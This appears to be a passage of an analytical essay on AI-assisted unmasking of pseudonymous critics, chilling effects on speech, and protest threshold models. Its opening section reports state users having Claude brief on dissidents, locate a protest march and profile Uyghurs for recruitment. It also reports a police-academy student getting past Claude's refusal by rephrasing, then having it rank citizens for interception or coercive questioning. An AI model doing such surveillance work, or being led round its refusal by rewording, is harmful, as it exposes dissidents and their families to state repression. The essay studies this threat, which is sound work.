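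Chinese local offices used Claude mainly for paperwork. A municipal cyber police unit produced daily reports on politically sensitive incidents and tracked "Teacher Li", a well-known X account that publishes protest footage from inside China. A state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on overseas dissidents and asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It then wrote a manual so the rest of the bureau could do the same. An office that monitors religious groups, whose work once took many teams of analysts, used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month.

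Two operations came closer to the methods that Lermen and colleagues tested. In one, a user whom Anthropic links to the Chinese government, probably a contractor, collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The user had Claude match identities across platforms and look for Uyghurs in Syria who might be open to recruitment. In the other, S2T or someone acting for it gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts. Claude estimated each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning, and rated its confidence. This resembles the first stage of unmasking, in which a model turns posts into a profile. But the project was still a pilot when Anthropic found it, and Anthropic does not report that anyone used the profiles to find names.

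None of the surveillance cases shows an agent naming the author of a pseudonymous account from its posts alone. This suggests that governments had better options or had not yet adopted the method, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic can see only its own customers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen banned users move to open models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. The cases also all predate Fable 5.2, which recognised authors best among the models Desai and colleagues tested.

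Pundyk and colleagues at the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, think these cases show AI replacing some of the translators, analysts and engineers that repression abroad used to require. In *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, they are also concerned that an assistant can compile scattered posts and public records into reports that locate people and expose their weaknesses. They suggest that companies watch for customers who combine social media monitoring, location-finding and political profiling, since each can look harmless on its own.

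The Citizen Lab researchers caution that this evidence covers only what one company could detect in a few months, that some of the attributions are uncertain, and that no case shows that online reconnaissance led to a physical attack. They suspect that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI encounter similar operations, but the companies have no common standard for reporting them.

Anthropic says nearly all the state-aligned users targeted the communities their governments always had, such as Tibetans, Falun Gong followers and opponents of the Iranian regime. Klein likewise told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. This counts against the idea that cheap analysis immediately leads states to pursue new kinds of critic. But an office that can investigate thousands of people a month can reach many more members of the same community. The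 religious affairs office's targets ranged from senior Catholic cardinals to private citizens.

### Who acts on a name

Once a government has a name, someone such as a police officer, judge, employer or border official still has to act on it. The power that cheap unmasking adds depends on how much work it takes to act on each name.

Suppose a police force has 100,000 officer-hours a year for dealing with online critics, the working time of about sixty officers. Identifying one critic by hand takes 40 hours. A language model supplies a list of 30,000 names, and an officer spends an hour checking each name before acting on it. These figures and the hours in the table are invented. For simplicity, every name passes the check.

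| Penalty | Hours to impose it | People punished, named by hand | People punished, named by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | 400 | 227 | 249 |
| Warning in person | 8 | 2,083 | 11,111 |
| Automated penalty | 0.1 | 2,494 | 30,000 |

If the government prosecutes everyone it names, a language model lets it punish only about 10% more people, because nearly all the work comes after identifying them. The number rises fivefold with warnings and twelvefold with automated penalties, at which point the force has no names left to act on. A shortage of courts and prison cells therefore limits the effect of easier unmasking only if the government uses them.

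Mass arrest is the most expensive response, and governments tend to use it in a crisis. When protests spread across Iran in January 2026, the authorities killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000, according to Vesteinsson. Some of the prisoners had only posted on social media. Iran was able to imprison almost eight times as many people as the 6,388 whom the Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled in a year. But police can arrest people at a demonstration without knowing their names, so the number of prisoners doesn't show how many online critics Iran could find and prosecute in an ordinary year.

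In quieter times, governments more often punish selectively. A student at a Chinese police academy had Claude sort ten private citizens by how the police should handle them. Claude listed some to be intercepted before they could file a petition, and others to be summoned for coercive questioning or closely watched. It had refused a related request before the student rephrased it. Unmasking critics adds little to work on this scale, because knowing who they are doesn't show which ones are dangerous.

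Warning a critic takes less effort than punishing one. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email*, reports that federal agents went to David Streever's home five months after he sent a harsh email to the head of ICE. A court has since barred the government from threatening him further. Agents didn't have to unmask Streever, since he had emailed the official directly, but they could make the same visit to the owner of a pseudonymous account. Meta's notice to users may also act as a warning, since they learn from it that the government wants to know who they are.

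Automated penalties need almost no officers if the government already controls something the target needs. The Chinese officials who turned bank depositors' health codes red could restrict their movements by changing a database entry. Iran could in principle refuse a named critic access to Internet Pro. The Qom unit's tools included a bot that files mass complaints against Telegram accounts, which can silence an account without anyone identifying its owner. Revoking a visa is slower but still doesn't require a criminal trial. In March 2025 the US State Department began an initiative to revoke the visas of students it accused of "pro-Hamas" activity.

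Governments have far less power over critics abroad, and an exile whose name becomes known is unlikely to be physically attacked or abducted. Freedom House counted 854 physical attacks, abductions and similar acts against exiles between 2014 and 2022, according to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. That is about 95 a year for 38 governments combined, though many cases probably go unrecorded. More governments have since joined in, and *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025) reports 48 for the decade to 2024.

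The exile's relatives are easier to reach. The user who profiled Uyghurs in Syria looked specifically for people with family still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that only China's domestic security services could use that information, because someone in Xinjiang would have to pressure the family.

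## Whether fear of being identified silences people

Most critics will never meet a police officer, however many names a language model supplies. Unmasking can still affect them if they keep quiet to avoid it. Economists would treat this as a decision about costs and benefits, in which a person speaks if

B > p × q × C

B is what speaking is worth to the person, including the satisfaction of telling the truth. The chance that someone identifies them is p, and the chance that they are punished once identified is q. C is the harm the punishment would do, in the same units as B.

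Suppose posting a complaint about a minister is worth $50 to an office clerk, who thinks one in twenty identified critics loses a job worth $20,000. (These figures are invented.) If the clerk puts the chance of identification at 1%, the expected cost is $10 and the clerk posts. At 27%, the recall extrapolated earlier for a pool of 100 million people, the expected cost is $270 and the clerk stays silent. A colleague who values speaking at $500 posts in both cases. The higher chance of identification therefore silences people who value speaking at between $10 and $270, but how many such people there are can only be learned by observation.

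The probabilities in the rule are the speaker's own estimates and may be very inaccurate. For the short-staffed police force in the earlier example, a language model raised p but lowered q, so the true risk of prosecution hardly changed. A critic who had heard only that AI can now identify anybody would think the risk had risen sharply, and the panopticon bluff depends on this kind of mistake.

Fear of being unmasked may deter newcomers more than people who have posted for years. Someone who thinks ten years of comments have already given them away gains little safety by stopping now, while a person who has never posted gains much more by staying out.

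### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed PRISM, a large online surveillance programme that the NSA had been running for years. Any sudden change in people's behaviour that month was therefore probably a response to learning about the programme.

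Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for such a change in Wikipedia's readership. Views of articles about terrorist groups and their techniques fell by nearly 30%, according to a summary by Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow (*Chilling Effects*, 2016). Views fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially private.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, more cautiously describes the fall in readership as coinciding with the disclosures. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing was two months earlier, so readership may have been unusually high that spring and already falling for that reason.

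The effect on Google searches was smaller. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, asked people to rate how sensitive 282 search terms were, then tracked searches for those terms in eleven countries. In the United States, searches for words that might interest the government fell slightly while searches in general kept growing. Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, reports that Tucker had seen good reasons to expect no effect, since many people might not care about the revelations.

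Some people summed up the fall in Google searches as Americans no longer searching for forbidden words. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, calls that summary "a wild exaggeration". Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* puts the fall found in the Google studies at 5% and adds that searches returned to normal after a few months.

Neither study measured speech, so we can't use the 5% and 30% figures to estimate how many critics would stop. Someone who looks up a terrorist group out of idle curiosity loses almost nothing by not doing so, and even a tiny risk may stop them. Political criticism usually matters more to the person making it, but the punishment can also be far worse.

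An experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff came closer. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. She was testing the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet and so make the minority look even smaller. Most participants supported or tolerated government surveillance, and, as the theory predicts, they were more willing to speak when they thought most people agreed with them than when they thought most people didn't.

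According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016), the effect depends on people both knowing about the surveillance and accepting it as necessary. This makes the result hard to apply to dissidents, who presumably don't accept it. The participants were also responding to an invented post and faced no prospect of punishment. The experiment is better evidence about people in the political mainstream, who may hide a doubt because they sense that others don't share it. In a 2025 book also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney treats this kind of conformity as central to the subject, arguing that people who feel watched conform more to what they think others expect of them.

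### Real names in South Korea and China

A rule that makes users register their identities is a more direct test, because it changes how easily the authorities can find a speaker. In July 2007, South Korea began requiring websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to verify users' identities before letting them post. Users could keep their nicknames, but online libel carried up to three years in prison.

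*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) compared posts from before and after the law on two sites. One was the politics board of a large portal, where people wrote under nicknames. The other was a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, so the law should have made little difference there.

Daily posts on the nickname board fell 16%, from 462 in the three weeks before the law to 388 in the three weeks after. Over the same weeks of 2006, they had risen slightly. The number of people posting each day barely changed, so the same people seem to have been writing less. On the newspaper forum, both daily posts and the number of people posting rose.

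The content of posts changed more. Over sixty days, the share of posts on the nickname board with swear words fell from 5.2% to 3.7%, and the share with slanderous expressions fell from 31% to 23%. The study's list of slanders included a vulgar nickname for the president, so some of what disappeared was political.

The drop in posting didn't last, and over six months the number of posts and of participants rose sharply. Cho and Kim conclude that participation depends more on the issues of the day than on the law. South Korea's presidential election that December probably brought many people to a politics board whatever they thought about registration.

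Of the people who had posted on the nickname board in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after it, compared with 37% in the same period of 2006. If the 2006 rate was normal, about one in six of the people who would have come back did not. The drop was mostly among people who had posted only once, while the heaviest users took part more than before. But the return rate on the newspaper forum rose by eleven percentage points between the same two years, so the six-point difference on the nickname board could easily have a cause other than the law.

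The law also changed less than its name suggests, because most large Korean sites already verified identities when people signed up, and existing members did not have to do anything new. For them, the law may have been mainly a reminder that the site could identify them. This makes the modest effect less surprising and South Korea a weak guide to what happens when people actually lose their anonymity.

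The Korean regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9% under the country's real-name law, according to Poynter (2012). Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that abusive commenters moved to foreign news sites, which the law did not cover. South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in 2012, partly because it could silence people who had something important to say but were afraid to be identified.

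China made users of Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, register their real identities from 16 March 2012. *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (Fu, Chan and Chau, 2013) tracked 166,725 users with large followings. The total number of posts did not fall significantly, but 34.3% of the users who had posted in the 99 days before the deadline posted nothing in the 99 days after it.

Many of them would have stopped anyway. Users who gave their location as Hong Kong, Taiwan or somewhere else outside the rule's reach provide a comparison. Fu and colleagues found that the odds of stopping were 2.1 times as high for mainland users, after allowing for other differences between accounts. If about 34% of mainland users stopped, this implies a rate of about 20% elsewhere, or a gap of roughly 15 percentage points. This gap probably overstates the effect of registration, because people on the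 mainland had another reason to be careful. Bo Xilai, a prominent politician, fell from power on 15 March, the day before the deadline, and the scandal was heavily censored.

Fu and colleagues matched 3,000 people who had stopped posting with 3,000 similar people who carried on, and compared their posts from before the deadline. Those who stopped had more often used terms such as "democracy", "Cultural Revolution" and "National People's Congress". Fu and colleagues suspect that registration selectively silenced people who wrote about politics, but they call the finding preliminary and note that some of those who stopped may have opened new accounts.

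Another reason for doubt is that the two groups may have differed in when they were most active, as well as in what they cared about. The words typical of people who stopped also included Women's Day and White Day, a romantic holiday on 14 March. Many of the political terms related to events in the first half of March, such as the annual session of the legislature.

Users also did not all have to comply at once. GISWatch reports that, a few weeks before the deadline, the head of Weibo's parent company said more than 40% of new users had failed verification. Microbloggers kept discussing sensitive subjects in code words. *Managing the micro-self*, based on 22 interviews with Weibo users and editors in 2012 and 2013, rejects the popular image of Chinese users as either obedient or resistant and stresses the role internet companies played between users and the state. If a company enforces a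 verification rule loosely, its users may not feel much easier to identify than before.

### Showing where Weibo's users are

A law that lets officials identify a commenter is different from a feature that tells other readers something about the commenter, and Cho and Kwon (2015) treat the two separately in a study of Korean news comments. Weibo provided a large test of such a feature on 28 April 2022, when it began without warning to show every user's province, or their country if they were abroad, next to their posts and comments. Officials had justified such displays as protection against misinformation and foreign interference.

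When user locations began to be disclosed, Yang and Xu (2025) were already checking 165 government and media accounts every five minutes, often enough to catch many comments before censors deleted them (*User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*). Overseas users did not comment less after the disclosure. On posts about international affairs, their comments briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post, then returned to the usual level.

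People inside China commented less, but only on some subjects. Their comments on posts that mentioned a Chinese province fell from 8.21 per post to 0.42. Most of the lost comments came from people in other provinces, who had also written a disproportionate share of the criticism. People commenting on their own province also commented less, but only briefly. Comments on national and international news held steady.

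Yang and Xu conclude that fear of the state was not the main cause. Someone afraid of officials should be most careful about criticising those in their own province, who can most easily punish them, but the people who criticised their own province's officials were the ones who came back. The replies had changed, with more readers insulting a critic's region once they could see where the critic lived. In one exchange, a user from Fujian mentioned the mafia in a discussion of the north-east's shrinking population and got replies about Fujian's fraudsters.

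The persistence of overseas critics is weaker evidence against chilling effects than it sounds, because the labels hardly changed the chance that the Chinese government would identify a speaker. A label reading "Canada" leaves a writer hidden among a very large number of people, and Weibo already held this information and could have handed it to the state.

Li, Xu and Guo (2026), in *Location, Location, Reaction*, studied the same policy and emphasised its silencing effect more. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism*, they analysed more than 160,000 comments and found that people became less likely to post negative ones on posts by government-run accounts. They argue that the display can have the opposite effect on posts by other kinds of account, because some people respond to a loss of privacy with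 defiance. Zhu's *Privacy cynicism and diminishing utility of state surveillance* examined 24 million comments and found that in the policy's early stage, when Weibo labelled only people posting about the war in Ukraine, it labelled supporters of Ukraine most often. The "privacy cynicism" of the title is a third possible response, in which people who believe they have no privacy left stop changing their behaviour to protect it.

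### Forums whose users lost their anonymity

The closest thing to mass unmasking that researchers have studied happened in Sweden. In September 2014 it emerged that a group of journalists called Researchgruppen could identify many users of Flashback, an anonymous discussion forum that a third of Swedes use. The journalists later named a handful who had written hateful posts. Only people who had registered before March 2007 were at risk. Those who registered after that discussed the same news on the same site, so they make a natural comparison group.

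*The Effect of Anonymity in Social Media on Fake News Sharing* (Jansson and von Essen, 2026) analysed 1.98 million political posts. Compared with later registrants, the exposed users cut their references to fake-news sites by about a quarter, but not their references to legitimate news. The drop was concentrated in discussions of immigration and domestic politics.

An earlier analysis of hate speech on the forum, *Cyberhate Anonymity and the Risk of Being Exposed* (von Essen and Jansson, 2018), found that the share of exposed users' posts that were hateful fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or about a fifth of the 7% average. The exposed users also wrote fewer posts overall. The size of the fall in the hateful share is uncertain because the program that classified the posts recognised only 53 of 290 posts that a human had marked as hateful, in a test described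 in *We are not anonymous* (Jansson, 2018).

The details fit the decision rule well. Hateful posts about foreigners declined, but some of the people who stopped writing them wrote more hatefully about women. Swedish law prohibits hate speech about race, origin or faith, but at the time it did not cover gender. The writers seem to have dropped posts that could get them prosecuted and partly replaced them with posts that could not. *Misogynistic and Xenophobic Hate Language Online* (von Essen and Jansson, 2020) reports the same switch.

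If news of the leak also frightened people who had registered later, the comparison understates its effect. On the other hand, these people had something to be ashamed of in front of their employers and neighbours. An unmasked dissident may face prison, which is much worse, but may also be admired by friends and strangers. It isn't obvious which of them would be easier to silence.

A more recent case could have been even more informative. Economics Job Market Rumors is an anonymous forum where economists share job news and often post abuse. In *Anonymity and Identity Online*, Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2024) worked out how the site generated its four-character usernames and used this to attribute IP addresses to 66.1% of about seven million posts. They announced their results in 2023. Many of the forum's users, or their colleagues, would have understood exactly what had happened.

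Yet no published study appears to have measured how posting changed after the announcement. *Anonymous Attention and Abuse* (Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen, 2025) ends its data in May 2023 because, according to a footnote, the announcement "significantly changed the content and discourse" on the site, but it gives no figures. Users might have become more polite, written less, or spent their time discussing the three economists.

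The only randomised evidence comes from a setting with much lower stakes, a 2022 conference on artificial intelligence where named reviewers risked, at worst, annoying a colleague. Some reviewers could see one another's names while discussing papers and others could not. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) reports that the anonymous reviewers wrote an average of 0.53 comments per paper and the named ones 0.46, about an eighth fewer.

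### Arrests of well-known Saudis

Saudi Arabia has gone much further than revealing people's names, imprisoning prominent people for what they had written online. *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020) studied what happened after these imprisonments, using more than 300 million tweets, along with Google searches, from 2010 to 2017.

Prison deterred the prisoners themselves, who dissented less online afterwards, but their Twitter followers criticised the ruling family more and called more often for regime change. Other prominent critics continued as before. The arrests also drew attention to the prisoners and their causes, which may have made speaking out seem more worthwhile. Anger probably played a part too, as it seems to have among some dissidents in communist Poland.

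This is the best evidence that punishing a few people can fail to frighten the rest. But the prisoners were famous and had spoken under their own names. Saudis already knew that the government punished well-known critics, so the arrests gave an obscure follower with a pseudonym no new reason to expect the same. Arresting a few dozen unknown people for posts they had thought were anonymous would raise the followers' own estimate of p, which the celebrity arrests left largely unchanged.

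### Why the findings disagree

Some of the conflict comes from counting all posts instead of the risky ones. Suppose one post in twenty is risky, and fear removes a quarter of those. The total then falls by only 1.25%, which is too small to detect on a site where traffic varies by far more than that from week to week. So Fu and colleagues could have found no significant drop in total posts on Weibo even if registration had silenced a large share of political critics. Flashback found larger effects partly because it looked at particular kinds of post.

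The drop in critical posts can likewise understate how many people have stopped posting if others post more in defiance. If three in ten critics stop and the others each post 20% more, the number of critical posts falls by only 16%.

People who leave a site may still be speaking elsewhere, and a study of one platform can't distinguish them from people who have stopped. The Koreans who moved to foreign news sites were still speaking, and Korean readers could still find them. In a country that blocks foreign sites, a writer who made the same move would lose most of their audience at home.

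A study lasting a few weeks can capture the effect of a shock, but people soon forget the news that caused it. Over six months, an election or a scandal can hide the rule's effect. Nearly all these studies also begin with people who were already posting, so they miss those who never start, such as a student who decides at eighteen that politics is too dangerous to write about. Over ten years, this kind of silence could be larger than everything the studies measured, or it could be negligible.

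### How much risky speech people withhold

The most useful measurements come from cases in which speakers themselves became easier to identify, or at least had reason to think so:

| What changed | What researchers counted | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists could identify Swedish forum users | References to fake-news sites | 25% |
| Journalists could identify Swedish forum users | Share of posts classed as hateful | 20% |
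| South Korea required identity checks | Share of posts with slanderous expressions, over 60 days | 27% |
| South Korea required identity checks | All posts on a politics board, over three weeks | 16% |
| Reviewers could see one another's names | Comments in discussions of papers | 12% |

The table leaves out Weibo's location display because it did little to help the state find anyone. It also leaves out the Snowden studies because they measured reading and searching rather than speech.

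On this evidence, people probably withhold between 10% and 30% of their risky speech in the first months after they learn that someone could identify them. This range is a judgement, because the five figures measure different things and come from only three events. Some of the speech counted as withheld will have moved elsewhere, which would make the true figure lower.

All three events took place in democracies or among academics, so the estimate could be too low or too high for a dictatorship. Prison is a stronger deterrent than embarrassment, so the share could be well above 30%, perhaps half or more. But people who still criticise a dictatorship have already accepted some risk, since the most fearful stopped long ago or never started. How many of them would stop depends on how many relied on a pseudonym, because cheap unmasking gives those people much more reason to stop than it gives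 people who had always assumed the police could find them.

Lermen and colleagues did not study how the people whose accounts they linked would react. No published study appears to have tested whether people speak less once they know that a model can unmask them for a few dollars. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of a forum's users what a model had inferred from their old posts, then comparing what the two halves wrote over the next year.

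## How silence affects the ability to organise

Losing 10% to 30% of its risky speech might do little harm to an opposition movement. Someone who reads a hundred angry posts about a minister would hardly notice if twenty were missing. The loss matters more if the missing posts are the earliest, because people decide whether to speak or march partly based on how many others already have.

### Why a hated government can look popular

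Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on this dependence. Each person has a private opinion, x, which runs from 0 for complete agreement with the government to 1 for complete agreement with the opposition. In public they must choose a side. If they expect a share S of the population to support the opposition openly, they will do so too when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

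F is what a person gains socially from being known as an opponent of the government, and f is what they gain from being known as a supporter. Each grows with the size of its camp. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. The formula leaves out any hope of changing the government, because one person among millions has almost no influence on that.

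Preference falsification can therefore sustain itself. When almost nobody openly opposes the government, even people who loathe it may praise it, which keeps public opposition low. But if a minor event raises public opposition slightly, the people who were closest to switching will join, which raises it again and draws in more. The government can lose most of its public support in weeks even though nobody's private opinion has changed.

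In Kuran's model, everyone's public position is attached to their name. A pseudonym lets people speak honestly without giving up the rewards of seeming loyal, and their readers learn that the opposition may be larger than it looks. Cheap unmasking could take this option away. Pseudonymous posts were never a very reliable sign of the opposition's size, though, because one person can run many accounts.

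Kuran's examples are the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79, all of which surprised nearly everyone involved. Kuran chose them because they were surprising, so they can't show how many governments with as much hidden opposition never fell.

Appearing popular may also increase a ruler's real support. *Endogenous Popularity*, by Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, reports experiments in four Russian surveys, which found that changing how popular Vladimir Putin seemed changed how many respondents supported him. If silence makes a ruler look popular, it may therefore turn some private opponents into real supporters, who would not join an uprising.

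### One hundred people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how little it can take to stop a movement from growing. In its example, each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's threshold. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 acts alone and breaks a window. That brings in the person with a threshold of 1, the two of them bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

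Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others, which raises the average threshold by only 0.01. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter.

Cheap unmasking could have this effect if the second person is a pseudonymous commenter who now expects the police to identify them. Deterring someone who would have joined later would do less damage. If the person with a threshold of 60 had moved to 61 instead, 60 people would have joined before the riot stopped growing. Early speakers also have the most reason to fear identification, since the police can easily visit two people but not 60,000.

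Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds are all close to the average, hardly anyone joins. As they spread out, the number who join rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. The same method shows what happens if fear raises everyone's threshold by one:

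| Standard deviation of thresholds | Number who join if the average is 25 | Number who join if the average is 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5 | Nearly 100 | 4 |
| 20 | Nearly 100 | Nearly 100 |

In the top row, nobody is bold enough to start, so more fear changes nothing. In the bottom row, enough people will act early that losing some of them would not stop the crowd, and even raising the average to 30 would not. Extra fear changes the outcome only in a narrow range between these two cases.

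Having several bold people gives similar protection. If ten people will riot even if nobody else does, and the other ninety will join once any five have started, the government must frighten at least six of the ten to prevent a riot.

People are also less predictable than fixed thresholds imply. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) added a little randomness, so that people occasionally joined too early, failed to join or dropped out. In simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's tipping point, nearly everyone ended up taking part in about a quarter of the groups when thresholds were fixed. With an average error rate of 3%, nearly everyone took part in every group within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took only ten rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict.

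Randomness of this size acts much like a wider spread of thresholds, and in the middle row of the table it would probably push participation beyond the four people at which it stopped. But in this model, no one is punished for acting too soon. Police who could identify the writer of a rash post by the next morning might silence that person before anyone followed.

A movement that fails can also try again. Granovetter calculated what happens when crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In 37% of them nobody is willing to start, and in another 14% one person starts but nobody is willing to be second. The same city can therefore have no unrest one week and a riot the next. If each gathering has a 10% chance of growing into something large, the chance that at least one in ten gatherings does so is 65%. If fear cut the chance for each to 5%, the total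 would fall to 40%, so fear would delay many uprisings rather than preventing them.

### Mondays in Leipzig

The best-known protest cascade took place in Leipzig in 1989. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas' Church on 4 September with banners calling for an open country. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) counts demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. The largest, on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, drew more than 300,000 people.

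In Granovetter's model, a larger crowd attracts people for reasons such as safety. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) adds that the crowd's size also informs them. It follows 42 Monday demonstrations, in five waves up to 1991, and argues that the turnouts made public what many East Germans had privately known about how bad the regime was. After that, it argues, the regime could not survive, and the demonstrations slowly died out because they had less left to reveal. On this account, a pseudonymous post is a weak substitute for a march because posting takes less effort and risk, and so is weaker evidence of how strongly people feel.

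The 1997 article includes a small model of why anyone joins a revolt. The regime falls if at least three of ten people revolt, and its fall is worth 1 to each of the ten. Revolting harms each person by a random amount between 0 and 1, which only they know. A person joins if that harm is less than the chance that they will be the decisive third rebel.

Lohmann found three outcomes in which everyone's expectations about the others are correct. In the first, nobody joins the revolt and it has no chance of success. In the second, each person joins with a probability of about 4%, and the revolt has about a 0.5% chance of success. In the third, each person joins with a probability of about 28%, and the chance of success is about 57%. The people and their grievances are the same in all three cases, and only their expectations of one another differ.

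Lohmann did not examine fear of identification, but it is easy to add to the model as an extra penalty for everyone who joins. Starting from the most hopeful outcome, the chance of success falls from 57% to 47% with a penalty of 0.05, and to 33% with a penalty of 0.10. Above about 0.11, nobody joins. A ten-person model can't supply figures for a real country, but it shows that a movement might survive several increases in risk and then collapse at the next one.

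The Leipzig marchers showed their faces and did not depend on pseudonyms. They met at a church that had held Monday prayers for peace since the early 1980s. Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) reports research finding that pastors' personal contacts formed a network covering the whole country.

Granovetter's article helps explain why such contacts matter. Suppose someone will riot once half of a crowd has joined, and sees 48 of 100 people rioting. They know 20 of the 100, and 15 of those have joined. If each friend counts as much as two strangers, the person perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. A congregation or a group of colleagues can provide this reassurance without anyone posting anything, although the Stasi had informants in many such groups.

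### How much opposition is hidden

Silence can hold back an uprising only if there are hidden opponents. Researchers try to count them with *list experiments*, which let people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes one from January 2015. Half of the respondents saw the names of three Russian politicians and said how many they supported, but not which. The other half saw the same names plus Putin's. The averages were 1.11 and 1.92, and the difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported Putin. When asked directly, 86% said they did, so few people seemed to be hiding their opinion.

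The gap appears to be much larger in China. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, reports that Carter, Carter and Schick found about 95% support for Xi Jinping when they asked directly and 65% to 70% when they used a list. They ran their surveys online in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time. Of the people who said directly that they would not take part in a protest, only 8% gave fear as the reason. The list version suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents away.

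Lists can create a gap even when nobody is hiding anything. In March 2021 Frye and colleagues asked Russians about Fidel Castro, whom respondents had little reason to lie about. Castro's support was 56% when respondents were asked directly and 34% when a list was used. People seem to undercount the items they agree with when a list gets longer. In a 2022 test that used statements instead of politicians' names, the false gap for Castro was 31 percentage points. The Chinese lists also consisted of statements, so a false gap of that size could account for the entire gap in Xi's support.

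The same flaw can't explain the result on fear, because undercounting would have lowered that figure. Careless answers could explain some of it. A person who picks a number at random pushes any list estimate towards 50%, and Truex warns that some people who take online surveys for money rush through them. But carelessness alone would produce these results only if around 60% or more of respondents had answered at random.

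*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used face-to-face surveys in both cities and the countryside instead of online panels. In a list experiment with 12,156 people in 2015, 23% trusted county officials. In a separate survey the year before, 38% said they did when asked directly. The 14-point gap is uncertain because the two surveys worded the question differently. It also concerns local officials, and most people in the direct survey were willing to rate their trust in them at or below the middle of the scale.

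Truex thinks that surveys almost certainly exaggerate support for the Chinese Communist Party but that its real support is still broad. Some other studies that used indirect questions found little or no exaggeration. Truex describes research in which about 42% of Chinese respondents opposed the present system, and about half of those opponents also rejected multi-party democracy. So people who dislike the government might not all follow the same movement.

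These results are compatible with hidden opposition among anywhere from a few per cent to about 30% of Chinese adults. Even a few per cent would be tens of millions of people, far more than it takes to start a cascade. China therefore probably has enough discontented people for an uprising, but few who are willing and able to go first.

### Organising on social networks

The Russian social network VK provides some of the best evidence that online contact helps people to protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied the wave of protests that began in Russia in 2011. People in cities where VK was popular might have protested more for other reasons, so the paper relied on a historical accident, VK's early spread to the home cities of students who had been at university with its founder. It compared those cities with the home cities of students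 who had attended the same university several years earlier or later.

According to the published abstract, a 10% increase in VK use raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. The researchers later published a correction online.

The social network VK seems to have helped protesters by making coordination easier, not by spreading criticism. Enikolopov and colleagues found that VK increased support for the government, and that cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. VK users usually went by their real names, so the study shows the value of having everyone on one network, not of pseudonyms. But if fear of unmasking drove people from one large forum into hundreds of private chats, organising could become harder even if nobody stopped talking.

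Ordinary users may matter more than famous ones in organising protests. In *Spontaneous Collective Action* (2017), Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld compared daily protests in 16 countries during the Arab Spring with tweets with known locations. Activity by people with few connections was followed by more protest, while there was some evidence that activity by the best-connected people was followed by less. Cheap unmasking newly exposes the less-connected users. However, the study did not measure whether people used their real names.

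*Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in Hong Kong that challenges the assumption that people are more willing to protest when they expect others to. Before the annual march on 1 July 2016, the researchers asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group of them how many students had said they were going. Students who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer did became more likely to.

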